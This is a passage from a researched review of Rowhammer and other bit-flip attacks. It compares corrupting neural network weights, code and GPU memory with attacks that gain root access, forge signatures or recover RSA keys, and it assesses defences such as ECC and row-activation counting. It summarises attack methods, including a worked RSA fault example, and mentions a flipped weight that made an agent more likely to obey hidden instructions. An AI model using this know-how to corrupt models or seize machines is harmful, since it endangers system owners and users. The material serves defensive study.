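| ResNet-50 | 311,808 | 8,091 | 2.59% |
| ResNet-50, quantized | 728,712 | 15,846 | 2.17% |
| GoogLeNet | 903,408 | 23,136 | 2.56% |
| GoogLeNet, quantized | 1,384,904 | 11,588 | 0.84% |
| DenseNet121 | 1,317,424 | 35,109 | 2.66% |
| DenseNet121, quantized | 2,666,280 | 13,944 | 0.52% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that quantization does not significantly reduce the opportunities for attack, but their counts are mixed. Quantization almost doubled the number of critical bits in ResNet-50 but halved it in GoogLeNet and cut it by 60% in DenseNet121. Still, an attacker who needs only one critical bit has more than 11,000 to choose from in each quantized model.

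### Bits that work across models

Retraining can make a list of critical weight bits useless, but it does not change the code, which depends on the model's structure and the compiler. Chen and colleagues trained each structure on three different sets of images and looked for code bits that were critical in all three versions. In most cases, about half of the critical bits in one version were also critical in the other two. ResNet-50 compiled with TVM had 4,334 such bits. The quantized GoogLeNet had only 1,994, about a sixth of the critical bits in its CIFAR-10 version.

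An attacker who knows a model's structure and compiler can look for critical bits in stand-in models, without the victim's weights or training data. About 70% of the bits that Chen and colleagues found this way were also critical in the victim model, compared with about 2% of randomly chosen bits. The search took an average of 41.4 hours per program, but its results apply to any model with the same structure and compiler.

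They then used Rowhammer on a computer with DDR4 memory to attack nine of the programs, five times each. The attacks lowered average accuracy to between 9.6% and 11.4%, about the level of guessing, and caused no crashes. An attack took 1.4 flips on average, and 1.4 to 1.6 for the quantized models. Only one flip is needed, but these averages include flips that had no effect, after which the attacker tried another bit. 71.1% of the attacks succeeded on the first try.

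Critical code bits are unlikely to lie over flippable cells by chance. In the memory that Chen and colleagues scanned, about one cell in 124,000 was flippable. If the code of the ResNet-50 in the table had stayed wherever the operating system first put it, there would have been only about a 3% chance that any of its 8,091 critical bits lay over a cell that flips in the right direction. The attack also depended on influencing which part of physical memory held the code.

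### One flip in a shared library

A framework that interprets a model's graph relies on shared libraries rather than machine code compiled for that model. PyTorch, TensorFlow and other frameworks can use OpenBLAS, an open-source library for matrix arithmetic, and programs that use it can share one copy in memory.

In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (2024), Li, Wang and colleagues describe FrameFlip, an attack that flips one bit in this library. The bit is in a conditional jump, an instruction that determines which code runs next based on a test. On x86 processors, "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by a single bit. Flipping that bit reverses the condition but leaves a valid instruction, which makes a crash less likely. If the jump is in the routine that multiplies matrices, the error can affect every layer that uses the routine.

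Li and colleagues tested 116 branches (points where the code can take either of two paths) on ten combinations of classifier and image set. The table gives each combination's accuracy after flipping its most damaging branch.

| Images | Classifiers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | VGG-16, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 | 71.6–76.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
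| Traffic signs | VGG-16, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 | 92.4–95.1% | 0.7–1.2% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | VGG-16, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 | 92.5–93.6% | 9.5–10.0% | 10% |
| Clothing | LeNet | 88.9% | 6.5% | 10% |

Attacking the same branch often worked on very different models. At least nine of the 116 branches reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing or below in all ten combinations. The attacker must know which library the victim uses but does not need the model's weights, structure or training data. Updating the model does not remove the fault, because the flipped bit is in the code that runs it.

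Li and colleagues demonstrated FrameFlip only for inference on a computer's main processor (CPU), and it works only if the victim's program loads OpenBLAS as a shared file instead of containing its own copy. Scientific and statistical programs also use OpenBLAS, so the attack may give them wrong results too if they multiply matrices through the damaged routine.

### CPU code that controls a GPU

Large language models mostly run on GPUs, but a CPU directs the work. PyTorch's just-in-time compiler compiles parts of a model while the program is running and saves them for reuse. CPU code then selects a saved version for each calculation and submits the work to the GPU. In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked this CPU code without changing the model's weights or the GPU's memory.

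The tests covered four language models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, two of which also accept images. Some flips suppressed or misdirected work meant for the GPU, and the models produced gibberish. Other flips made the program ignore a reusable compiled version and take a much slower route to the same answer. In Rowhammer attacks of this second kind, one request took between 76 and 107 seconds instead of about one second, and the output was identical. Five of the ten flips that slowed a model worked on all four models.

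An accuracy test would not reveal the slowdown. Most studies would also not count the flipped bit as critical, because it causes no crash, lock-up or loss of accuracy. But for someone waiting for an answer, a hundredfold delay may be as bad as an outage.

### Why the critical shares differ so much

The 2% that Chen and colleagues found isn't directly comparable to the 22% to 35% of critical bits that Gongye and Fei found in the code of their digit network's layers, because Gongye and Fei also counted crashes and lock-ups and set a lower threshold for lost accuracy.

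In Gongye and Fei's whole file, crashes and lock-ups account for nearly four-fifths of the critical bits. Only about 2,090 bits caused a severe loss of accuracy while the program kept running. Even if all of them were in the code, they would make up at most about 16% of it, and some may not have reduced the model to guessing. Chen and colleagues do not report how many flips caused crashes, so their 2% cannot be converted to the broader definition either.

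In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) reversed each of 154,554 conditional jumps in OpenBLAS, one at a time, while running ResNet-50. Accuracy fell in 85 cases, and the program crashed or timed out in another 148. The share of jumps that count as critical is therefore 2.7 times as large if the definition includes crashes and timeouts as well as accuracy losses.

| Study | Code tested | What counts as critical | Critical share |
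|---|---|---|---|
| Gongye and Fei | All instructions for a digit network on an accelerator | Crash, lock-up or loss of at least a fifth of the accuracy | 22–35%, depending on the layer |
| Chen and colleagues | Compiled models on x86 processors | Random guessing or badly distorted output, without a crash | 0.52–7.54%, depending on the program |
| Yan and colleagues | Conditional jumps in OpenBLAS | Any loss of accuracy | 0.06% |
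| Yan and colleagues | The same jumps | Any loss of accuracy, a crash or a timeout | 0.15% |

The shares for OpenBLAS are also low because the library contains many routines that an image classifier never calls, and a flip in an unused routine does nothing. The number of harmful jumps also depends on the program that calls the library. The 85 harmful jumps came from a test with a classifier written in C++. When Yan and colleagues ran ResNet-50 through PyTorch instead, only 29 jumps lowered its accuracy.

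### Does automatic search make models easier targets?

Chen and colleagues consider models easier targets because an attacker can test every flip automatically by measuring accuracy, whereas attacks on the code of other programs "can hardly be automated". Their experiment supports the claim about models, since a script can run the same test on any classifier without anyone understanding the code. Li and colleagues report that their search of the matrix routine took only tens of minutes.

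The second half is weaker because many ordinary programs allow an equally simple test. A script can check whether a login tool accepts a wrong password, whether a compressed file unpacks to the original, or whether a web server still responds. Chen and colleagues did not search any such program, so they have not shown that such a search would be harder.

The number of bits that serve the attacker's purpose probably matters more than whether a script can recognize success. If flipping any one of 2% of the bits in a model's code reduces it to guessing, random trials will find such a bit in 50 attempts on average. An attacker who wants a login tool to accept a wrong password needs a much more specific failure, which fewer bits are likely to cause. The same is true of an attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel one person's face and otherwise work normally. Overall accuracy would no longer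 be the right measure of success, and the search would probably take longer.

Wang and colleagues found that the software around a model can also be hard to search. They could measure both gibberish and delay automatically, but the relevant PyTorch code contained 36,861 conditional branches. Testing them all, at one minute each, would have taken almost 26 days, and three random samples of 20 branches contained none that had either effect. They therefore studied the source code by hand to narrow 181 files down to 34, then used an automatic analysis to rank the branches. Five of the 20 branches ranked highest for gibberish produced it, and ten of the 20 ranked highest for delay caused delays.

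## Chosen bit flips in conventional software

Attackers of conventional software usually want to log in without a password, obtain a secret key or take control of the whole machine, rather than just cause a crash. The number of bits that can achieve such a goal when flipped ranges from 29 in the password check of one login tool to billions in a Java program written for the attack.

### Login and privilege checks

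A login program checks the password, then jumps to one piece of code if it is right and another if it is wrong. Flipping one bit can reverse that jump, as FrameFlip reversed a jump in a mathematics library.

Xu, Chen and colleagues, in *An experimental study of security vulnerabilities caused by errors* (2001), injected single-bit errors into the code that authenticates users in an FTP file server and an SSH remote-login server. This code made up 2–8% of each program's instructions. Of the errors that took effect, 1–2% left the server permanently open to intruders and 43–62% crashed it. An attacker who flipped these bits at random would therefore cause roughly 20 to 60 crashes for every lasting breach.

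If only flips in the login code can open the server, at most 0.16% of all flips in the program's code do so (2% of 8%). *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2003) cites the same study for a figure of about 0.1% for SSH. In every compiled model that Chen and colleagues tested, at least 0.52% of the code was critical. A flip that ruins a model is thus much easier to find than one that opens a login server, although opening the server may be worth far more to an attacker.

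Gruss, Lipp and colleagues (2017), in *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses*, studied sudo, the Linux program that lets approved users run commands with administrator rights. They tested every single-bit change in selected parts of its code and found 29 that defeated the password check. The total for the system is higher, because the check of whether a user may run sudo at all can also be exploited, and Ubuntu 17.04 had 15 other programs that run with administrator rights.

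Gruss and colleagues' attacker could already run ordinary programs on the machine, which had DDR4 memory without a hardware defence against Rowhammer. They report that the attack took 44 to 138 hours, with stealthier versions taking longer. Linux distributors ship the same compiled copy of sudo to everyone, so one list of suitable bits works on every computer with that version.

*Mayhem* (2023) attacks a 32-bit variable in which sudo records whether the password matched. Flipping any of the 32 bits makes sudo accept a wrong password. The attack gained administrator rights 11 times in about ten and a half hours. Attacking this variable requires less precision than attacking sudo's instructions, where a flip one bit away from the intended one breaks sudo and may force a reboot.

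With so few suitable bits, it is unlikely that any of them will happen to be in a memory cell the attacker can flip. In the memory that Chen and colleagues scanned, the chance would be about 0.01% for the 29 bits in sudo, compared with about 3% for the code of their ResNet-50. The attack on sudo therefore also depended on influencing where the code was in memory.

### How one wrong signature reveals an RSA key

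RSA is a widely used method for signing data. The public key contains a number *N*, which is the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*, and an exponent *e*. To sign a message *x*, the owner computes

*S* = *x*<sup>*d*</sup> mod *N*

where *d* is a secret exponent and "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that *S*<sup>*e*</sup> mod *N* equals *x*. Anyone who can split *N* into its primes can calculate *d* and sign whatever they like, but for a number hundreds of digits long this is infeasible.

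Most RSA programs use the Chinese remainder theorem to compute signatures about four times as fast. They calculate the signature once modulo *p* and once modulo *q*, then combine the two results. *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001), an expanded version of a 1997 paper, showed that an error in one of the two results lets an attacker recover the private key.

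Take *p* = 11 and *q* = 13, so that *N* = 143, with *e* = 7 and *d* = 103. To sign the message *x* = 2, the program calculates

2<sup>103</sup> mod 11 = 8 and 2<sup>103</sup> mod 13 = 11

The signature is 63, the only number below 143 that leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 11 and a remainder of 11 when divided by 13. The check succeeds because 63<sup>7</sup> mod 143 = 2.

Suppose a bit flip turns the first result from 8 (1000 in binary) into 9 (1001). The only number below 143 that leaves remainder 9 when divided by 11 and remainder 11 when divided by 13 is 141, so the program issues 141 as the signature. This is wrong modulo 11 but still right modulo 13. The difference between it and the correct signature, 141 − 63 = 78, is therefore a multiple of 13 but not of 11. The greatest common divisor of 78 and 143 is 13, which is one of the secret primes, and dividing 143 by 13 gives the other.

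The mathematician Arjen Lenstra noticed that the attacker doesn't even need the correct signature. Checking the wrong one gives 141<sup>7</sup> mod 143 = 15, when the answer should be 2. The difference is 13, which again shares the factor 13 with 143. In general, if *Ŝ* is a signature that is wrong only modulo *p*, then

gcd(*x* − *Ŝ*<sup>*e*</sup>, *N*) = *q*

A computer can quickly find the greatest common divisor of numbers with hundreds of digits, so a single faulty signature on a known message is enough.

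The attack works with any number of flips, in any bits, as long as the error affects only one half of the calculation. The attacker therefore needs little precision about where the flip happens but more about when, because a signature takes only a moment to compute. Flipping a bit in a stored secret value that the program uses for only one of the primes would remove the timing problem, because it would corrupt every later signature.

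Other methods take more faults to break. Boneh and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need about 1,000 faulty signatures to recover a 1,024-bit key if the signer didn't use the shortcut, and about 10,000 faulty runs for Schnorr's identification protocol. The simplest remedy is to check each signature before releasing it. In the example, the check would give 15 instead of 2, and the program would discard the signature.

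Boneh and colleagues described their attacks as theoretical and knew of no physical experiments. They also warned that a rare, accidental computer error could expose a web server's key. *Beware of RSA Fault Attacks* (2022) recommends a study by Sullivan, Sippe and Wustrow of how such errors expose keys for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

### Replacing a strong key with a weak one

An attacker can also break RSA by changing a public key, which nobody keeps secret. *Flip Feng Shui* (Razavi, Gras and colleagues, 2016) describes such an attack. *N* is hard to factor only because it is the product of two large primes. Flipping one bit turns *N* into what is in effect a random number, which often has small factors. In the small example, flipping the fourth bit from the right in 143 (10001111) gives 135, which is 3 × 3 × 3 × 5. The attacker factors the new number, calculates a matching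 secret key and can then produce signatures that the computer accepts.

Razavi and colleagues found that, on average, flipping any one of roughly 225 bits in a 2,048-bit key, about 11% of the total, produced a number they could factor within an hour. They then attacked SSH logins between two virtual machines on the same computer, which had DDR3 memory. The attack required the computer to save space by keeping a single copy of memory contents that were identical in both machines. Of 300 automated attempts, 252 succeeded the first time, and every successful attack took less than 13 minutes.

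A second attack used two flips to make a victim install malicious software. One flip changed the address from which the computer downloads updates, for example from ubuntu.com to ubunvu.com. The other weakened a key that the computer uses to check that updates are genuine. There were 29 possible flips that turned ubuntu.com into a different valid address, and the researchers registered these addresses to keep attackers from using them. Ubuntu's two signing keys contain 8,192 bits, and flipping any one of 344 of them gave a number that the researchers could factor. The attack took less than ten minutes, and the victim's computer installed the package without a warning.

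VUSec, the research group that developed this attack, reports on its *Flip Feng Shui* page that the developers of GnuPG, the program that checks those keys, later strengthened it against the attack.

### Post-quantum signatures

Newer cryptography still has this problem. In *SLasH-DSA*, Boy, Purnal and colleagues (2025) used Rowhammer to attack SLH-DSA, a signature method that the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2024 to withstand quantum computers. They attacked the version in the widely used cryptographic library OpenSSL 3.5.1.

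SLH-DSA contains many one-time keys, each of which should sign only one value. An error in the right part of the calculation makes a one-time key sign a second, incorrect value, and each additional signature reveals more of the key. An attacker who collects enough faulty signatures can forge a signature on any message. As with RSA, any error in the relevant calculation works, but here the attacker has to cause errors repeatedly.

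The Rowhammer phase took one hour for a variant that adds no randomness to its signatures, which OpenSSL does not use by default. It took eight hours for a randomized variant, and the calculation that followed took about 24 minutes. The attacker had to run code on the same processor core as the victim and influence when the victim reserved memory.

When Boy and colleagues reported the attack, OpenSSL's security team replied that fault attacks are outside its threat model, the list of dangers it tries to protect against. Even security software often assumes that memory is reliable, so neural networks are not unusual in lacking built-in protection against bit flips.

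### Filling memory with suitable bits

Login tools and keys offer an attacker few suitable bits. Attackers can create many more if the victim runs a program that they wrote.

Java is designed to run untrusted programs safely. A Java virtual machine checks in advance that a program will use each object only as its type allows, and then relies on this check while the program runs. Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a program that passes the check but fills its memory with references to objects. A flip in almost any of these references makes it point to an object of the wrong type. The program can then read and write any of the virtual machine's memory and run any code there.

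In a 467-megabyte process, flips in about 70% of the bits, or some 2.7 billion, had this effect. On a computer with 128 megabytes of memory, the researchers flipped random bits anywhere in memory, including parts that belonged to other programs. The attack took over IBM's Java virtual machine in 998 of 3,032 trials and Sun's in 112 of 292. When the researchers instead caused errors by heating the memory chips to about 100°C with a 50-watt lamp, the attack succeeded in roughly 70% of some 15 attempts.

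In the ordinary Java programs that Messer and colleagues tested, only 7% to 13% of errors in the heap did any harm. An attacker who supplies the program can raise this share to 70%, so it is not a fixed property of Java or any other platform.

Seaborn and Dullien (2015) used bit flips to escape from Native Client, a Google system for running untrusted machine code in a restricted environment. Their program filled 250 megabytes with copies of one short instruction sequence. They could exploit 13% of the possible flips in that sequence, and thought more work would raise the figure.

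Their other attack targeted page tables, the lists an operating system uses to control which parts of physical memory each program can reach. A bit flip in an entry can point it to a different part of memory. If that part holds one of the attacking program's own page tables, the program can edit the table and give itself access to all the computer's memory. Seaborn and Dullien made this likely by having the operating system create enough page tables to fill most of memory. They then overwrote a program that runs with administrator rights.

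On a computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, only about 20 of an entry's 64 bits can redirect it to another existing location when flipped. Flips in higher address bits would point it beyond the installed memory. Seaborn and Dullien tested 29 laptops from 2010 to 2014 and saw bit flips in 15 of them, but warned that the sample was not representative.

### Three targets in the same memory

Attacks on newer memory show how much the choice of target matters. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) bypassed the Rowhammer protection in DDR5 memory. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* calls this the first Rowhammer attack to gain higher privileges on a standard desktop computer with DDR5. SC Media reports that the researchers gained administrator rights in less than two minutes.

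They also tested which of their SK Hynix memory modules allowed each of the older attacks. According to Notebookcheck, attackers could exploit page tables on all the modules, 2,048-bit SSH keys on 73% and sudo on 33%. Targets with more suitable bits were exploitable on more modules, and this is probably the main reason for the differences. Because the memory was the same in each case, the figures directly compare how exposed the targets are. No study has yet made such a comparison between a neural network and a conventional program.

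### How the attacks compare with attacks on models

The last row of the table gives a compiled image classifier from the study by Chen and colleagues for comparison.

| Target | What the attacker gains | Suitable bits | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login code (Xu and colleagues) | Lasting breach of a server | 1–2% of errors that took effect | 1 |
| sudo's password check (Gruss and colleagues) | Administrator rights | 29 | 1 |
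| RSA signature (Boneh and colleagues) | Secret key | Almost any in one half of the calculation | 1 |
| SSH public key (Razavi and colleagues) | Login to another virtual machine | About 225 per key | 1 |
| Ubuntu updates (Razavi and colleagues) | Installation of malicious software | 344 in the keys and 29 in the address | 2 |
| SLH-DSA signature (Boy and colleagues) | Forged signatures on any message | Any that disturb one part of the calculation | Repeated |
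| Java (Govindavajhala and Appel) | Control of the virtual machine | About 70% of the attack program's memory | 1 |
| Page tables (Seaborn and Dullien) | Access to all memory | About 20 of 64 per entry | 1 |
| Code of ResNet-50 (Chen and colleagues) | Accuracy reduced to guessing | 8,091 | 1 |

One flip is enough for most of these targets, so neural networks do not stand out in the number of flips needed. They have many more suitable bits than sudo or a single key, but an attacker can sometimes make conventional targets just as plentiful by creating more of them, as with page tables and Java. The attacker cannot do this with every program, whereas the critical bits of a large model are in memory whenever the model runs.

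The attacks differ most in the harm they cause. An attacker with administrator rights can read files, steal passwords, alter other programs and create accounts for later use, while one who ruins a classifier damages only the classifier. That damage can still be serious if the classifier steers a car, and administrator rights on an empty test computer may be of little use. But on an ordinary server, no loss of accuracy is as harmful as losing control of the machine. This counts against the broader wording of Gongye and Fei's claim.

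The harm also lasts longer than it does in a neural network. A flip in sudo has to remain in memory for only one login, because the attacker can then make permanent changes by ordinary means. Gruss and colleagues point out that the attacker can afterwards have the system reload a clean copy of sudo from disk, which removes the evidence. A flip in a model does harm only while it remains in memory, so reloading the model ends the harm.

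Failed bit-flip attempts are easier to notice in conventional software than in neural networks. A wrong flip in login code often crashes the program, while a wrong flip in a model's weights usually does nothing, so the attacker can try again unnoticed. Even a successful flip in conventional software can leave signs. If it reverses the password test, sudo accepts wrong passwords but rejects the correct one. If it alters a user's SSH key, the user can no longer log in with that key. Someone may report the problem, but probably after the attacker has got in.

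Conventional programs have an advantage when their results can be checked exactly. An RSA program can verify every signature before releasing it and catch the fault that would have exposed the key. A classifier's individual answers can't be checked this way, because the correct label isn't known in advance.

### Does control of the machine include control of the model?

A bit flip that gives an attacker administrator control of a machine also endangers any model running on it, because an administrator can normally rewrite the model's weights, replace its code or change its answers. A full count of the bits that endanger a model should therefore include those in sudo, the page tables and the update keys.

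This is correct for most models, but it applies equally to every other program on the machine. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of finding a flip that gives control of the machine. The chance of finding a usable flip in the program itself is 80% for a model and 5% for a database. If these chances are independent, the attacker has an 86% chance of compromising the model (1 − 0.7 × 0.2) and a 33.5% chance of compromising the database (1 − 0.7 × 0.95). Including attacks on the machine reduces the ratio between the two programs' chances of compromise from 16 to less than 3. If the attacker can always take over the machine, as the page-table result for the SK Hynix modules suggests, the two programs are equally vulnerable.

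The reply supports the view that models need protection but weakens the claim that they are special. It is also a reason to protect the operating system and memory first, since a defence inside the model does little against an administrator who can switch it off.

Some attacks on conventional software do not give the attacker access to the model. A stolen TLS key lets an attacker impersonate a server but not alter the programs on it. Taking over a Java virtual machine gives the attacker only the rights of that process. Similarly, an intruder in one guest virtual machine does not automatically control a model in another. Models that run on a GPU keep their weights in separate memory with its own page tables. *GPUBreach* (2026) attacks those page tables directly.

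Special hardware can also isolate a model from the rest of the machine. Intel's SGX runs programs in encrypted areas of memory called enclaves, which are meant to stay protected even if an attacker controls the operating system. An administrator could not simply rewrite the weights of a model inside an enclave, but could still shut the model down. However, the processor halts the whole computer if it detects a changed bit in enclave memory, and Gruss and colleagues used this to crash a machine within ten seconds. A flip anywhere in the 128-megabyte protected region would trigger the halt, so about a billion bits are critical.

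Controlling a model does not normally give an attacker control of the machine, since a classifier, for example, can only return labels. But a flipped weight could cause an agent that runs commands to misuse the rights its owner has given it. Rubey and colleagues found one fault that made their agent more likely to obey hidden instructions. If an agent with administrator rights had such a fault, an attacker could gain control of the machine through the model, without flipping bits in sudo or the page tables.

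## Whether memory hardware stops the flips

Since DDR4, memory chips have had built-in protection against Rowhammer, and many machines add ECC. Attackers have defeated both on some products, but on others researchers have tried and seen no flips. Gongye and Fei, however, largely assume that an attacker who wants to flip a bit can do so.

### Targeted refresh

Refreshing every row more often prevents flips but takes more time and power, so chip makers try to refresh only the rows at risk. Lin, Qu and colleagues explain in *GPUThor* (2026) that chips from DDR4 onwards look for rows that programs open often and give the neighbouring rows an extra refresh. The industry calls such designs Target Row Refresh.

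Targeted refresh is weak because a chip can track only a few rows at once. Memory chips divide their rows into banks, and each bank in the GPUs that Lin and colleagues tested has roughly 32,000 or 64,000 rows. The TRRespass attack got past the protection in DDR4 by opening many decoy rows, so that the chip lost track of the rows causing the flips. A later attack, Blacksmith, produced up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte. Phoenix, the attack that gained administrator rights on a DDR5 desktop, defeated targeted refresh in that newer memory too.

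Targeted refresh still stops simple attacks and forces attackers to study each design, but it doesn't guarantee protection. A chip that shows no flips may be safe, or nobody may have found the right attack yet.

### GPUHammer

*GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first attack to flip bits in the memory of an NVIDIA GPU. The GPU was an RTX A6000, a workstation card that uses GDDR6 graphics memory and that cloud companies also rent out. Graphics memory had looked like a harder target than a computer's main memory. According to the paper, it refreshes its rows at least every 32 milliseconds, which leaves less time to disturb them, and it may contain secret defences.

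GPUHammer found only about two flips per bank, or 16 per gigabyte, but that was enough to ruin a model. Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* reports that accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%, and University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* attributes the drop to a single flip in the exponent of a weight.

NVIDIA recommended switching on ECC and cautioned that the risk depends on the "DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings" (advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *GPUHammer*). ECC slows these cards by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory. *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

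In spring 2026, three further attacks on the A6000 showed that leaving ECC off also endangered the host, the computer that contains the card. All three used flips in GPU memory to take over the host. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) explains that the first two worked only if the host's IOMMU was off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can access. The third, GPUBreach, worked even with the IOMMU on.

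### Why ECC held in 2025 and failed in 2026

GPUThor, which Lin and colleagues published in August 2026, reports 22 flips in four banks of one A6000 with GPUHammer's method and 57,247 with its own. The card was the same, so the whole increase came from a better attack. With ECC off, the time needed to take over the host through this card fell from almost 22 hours to about one minute.

More flips also make ECC much less effective. NVIDIA's ECC protects memory in blocks of 16 bytes and corrects one flip per block, so an attacker needs at least two flips in the same block. If *n* flips are scattered at random over *W* blocks, the expected number of pairs that share a block is

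*n*(*n* − 1)/(2*W*)

A bank of the A6000 has about 8.4 million blocks. If flips land at random, the chance that GPUHammer's two flips per bank fall in the same block is about one in 8.4 million. GPUThor averages 14,311 flips per bank, so about 12 pairs per bank should share a block by chance. Lin and colleagues counted 53 such pairs in four banks, or about 13 per bank, so random scatter is enough to explain them.

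ECC was therefore a sound defence against GPUHammer, and it would still have corrected more than 99.8% of GPUThor's flips on this card. But an attacker needs only a few flips to get through. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused errors in four banks, 94 of which ECC detected but could not correct. They also caused one silent error, in which ECC treated three flips as a single flip and changed a fourth bit that had been correct.

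Each detected error stopped every program on the card until someone reset the card. These errors occurred about once an hour. If a cloud company needs 18 minutes to restore a machine, an attacker could keep it out of service about 23% of the time.

An attacker can also gain control through a detected error. The A6000 kept running for up to 10 milliseconds after detecting one, and programs could use the corrupted data during that time. Lin and colleagues used this delay to gain root access (full administrator rights) on a host with its IOMMU off. They used the silent error to gain root access with the IOMMU on. Both attacks corrupted the GPU's page tables. Finding suitable flips took about four days, and using them to gain control of memory took less than two minutes.

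With ECC on, Lin and colleagues demonstrated root access only on the RTX A6000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* also reports it for the RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000, but the researchers rented those cards from a cloud provider that did not let them switch ECC on. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August, and the researchers scheduled the release of their code for 15 November.

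To alter a model's weights without crashing the model, an attacker needs silent errors, meaning ones the hardware doesn't detect. These are much rarer than detected errors. One silent error in four banks, which hold half a gigabyte, is too few to establish a rate. If that were typical of the whole card, the memory holding a 16-gigabyte language model would have about 30 places where a silent error could occur. However, an attacker with root access can rewrite the weights without any further flips.

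### Counting every row opening

Targeted refresh fails because the chip tracks only a few rows. A newer method, Per-Row Activation Counting, counts how many times each row opens. When a count reaches a set limit, the chip signals the memory controller to pause, then refreshes the neighbouring rows. JEDEC, which writes memory standards, added this method to DDR5 as an option in 2024.

In the GPUs that Lin and colleagues tested, the fewest row openings that caused a flip ranged from about 12,300 to 15,800 across cards. GPUThor could open a row up to 110,000 times between two regular refreshes. If the chip counted each row's openings and refreshed its neighbours whenever the count reached 5,000, a row could be disturbed at most about 10,000 times before a refresh, because it has one neighbour on each side. That is too few to flip even the weakest of these cells. Opening decoy rows would not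 help the attacker, because it would not reset the other rows' counters.

The limit has to be low enough to protect the weakest cells in the chip, so denser chips need a lower one. Simply counting how often a row is opened can also underestimate the disturbance. In RowPress, which Luo, Olgun and colleagues described in 2023, keeping a row open for a long time disturbs neighbouring rows, so bits flip after far fewer openings. To stop it, the memory would have to count a long opening as several short ones, or the controller would have to close rows sooner.

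A cheaper method, Refresh Management, counts row openings across a whole bank and gives the chip extra time for protective refreshes when the total is high. Lin and colleagues suggest that this may be why some graphics memory resisted GPUThor. They recommend both per-row and per-bank counting as defences, but tested neither. Owners cannot add per-row counters to memory chips they already have, so even perfect per-row counting would leave existing machines exposed for years.

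### Which memory has withstood attack

The position in late 2026 differs by type of memory:

| Memory | Main built-in protections | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| DDR4 main memory | Targeted refresh; ECC in many servers | Attackers have defeated both |
| DDR5 main memory | Targeted refresh; ECC inside each chip; activation counting as an option | Attackers have defeated targeted refresh and the ECC inside the chips |
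| GDDR6 graphics memory | Targeted refresh; optional ECC | Flips on RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000; root access with ECC on only on the A6000 |
| HBM2 high-bandwidth memory | Targeted refresh in at least some chips | No flips from GPUThor on an NVIDIA A30 |
| GDDR7 and HBM3 | ECC inside each chip | GPUThor's tests did not include them |

GPUThor also produced no flips on NVIDIA's RTX 3080 Mobile, A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 or Ada-generation workstation cards. The A10 has the same type of processor as the A5000 and A6000, so a card's generation alone does not determine whether it is vulnerable. Lin and colleagues tested one gigabyte of memory on each of these cards and warn that a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

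Other reports describe a wider problem. TechSpot's *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel level control* reports a study in which researchers gained control of computers with Ada-generation cards as well as older Ampere ones. Cards of the same generation can contain different memory chips, which could explain the disagreement. According to *GPUBreach*, NVIDIA's security notice suggests that cards from four generations, Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell, may be affected. Researchers have not demonstrated this for all four.

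The largest models are less exposed than GPUHammer's headlines implied, because data centres mostly run them on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), for which the evidence of a practical attack is weakest. Olgun and colleagues measured Rowhammer in HBM2 chips in the laboratory in 2023, so HBM is not immune, but flipping bits on a test bench is much easier than doing so from an ordinary program on a rented GPU. Server GPUs from the A100 onwards can also confine a detected error to the program it affects instead of stopping the whole card, but they still rely on ECC that three flips in one block can defeat.

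### The corrupted chatbots in CNN's report

On 29 October 2026, CNN reported that attackers can corrupt chatbots through hardware, in a story about research by the security firm Eclypsium (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). Eclypsium describes the work as a demonstration with NVIDIA (Garland, 2026, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*).

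*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, a Taiwanese news story by 何 (2026), gives two examples. In one, the researchers remotely changed a model's weights to make it give a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

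The published accounts describe a different route from Rowhammer. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) explains that the attacker tampers with the software or firmware (the built-in software that controls a device) of the computer running the model. The easiest target is the host, including its operating system and graphics drivers. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a component with enough privileges can change a model in memory after the usual checks have approved it.

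The research therefore provides no evidence that attackers can flip bits in well-protected memory. It does show what they could do to a model after taking over the host, whether through GPUThor or an ordinary software flaw. ECC offers no protection at that stage, because when a privileged program writes a new weight, the memory computes new check bits to match, and the altered weight passes the error check.

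According to 何, NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory access protections block them. That is a reasonable answer if the protections are on and the attacker does not control them.

### What an attacker needs first

A Rowhammer attacker must be able to run a program on the hardware that holds the victim's data. On a GPU, this means sharing the card with the victim in the cloud or having an ordinary user account on the same machine. Someone who can only send messages to a chatbot does not have this access. A stranger on the internet normally doesn't have it on a home computer either, which is why Tom's Hardware considers shared servers the more likely target. A company that runs its model on machines it doesn't share removes most of this risk, unless an intruder has already got in.

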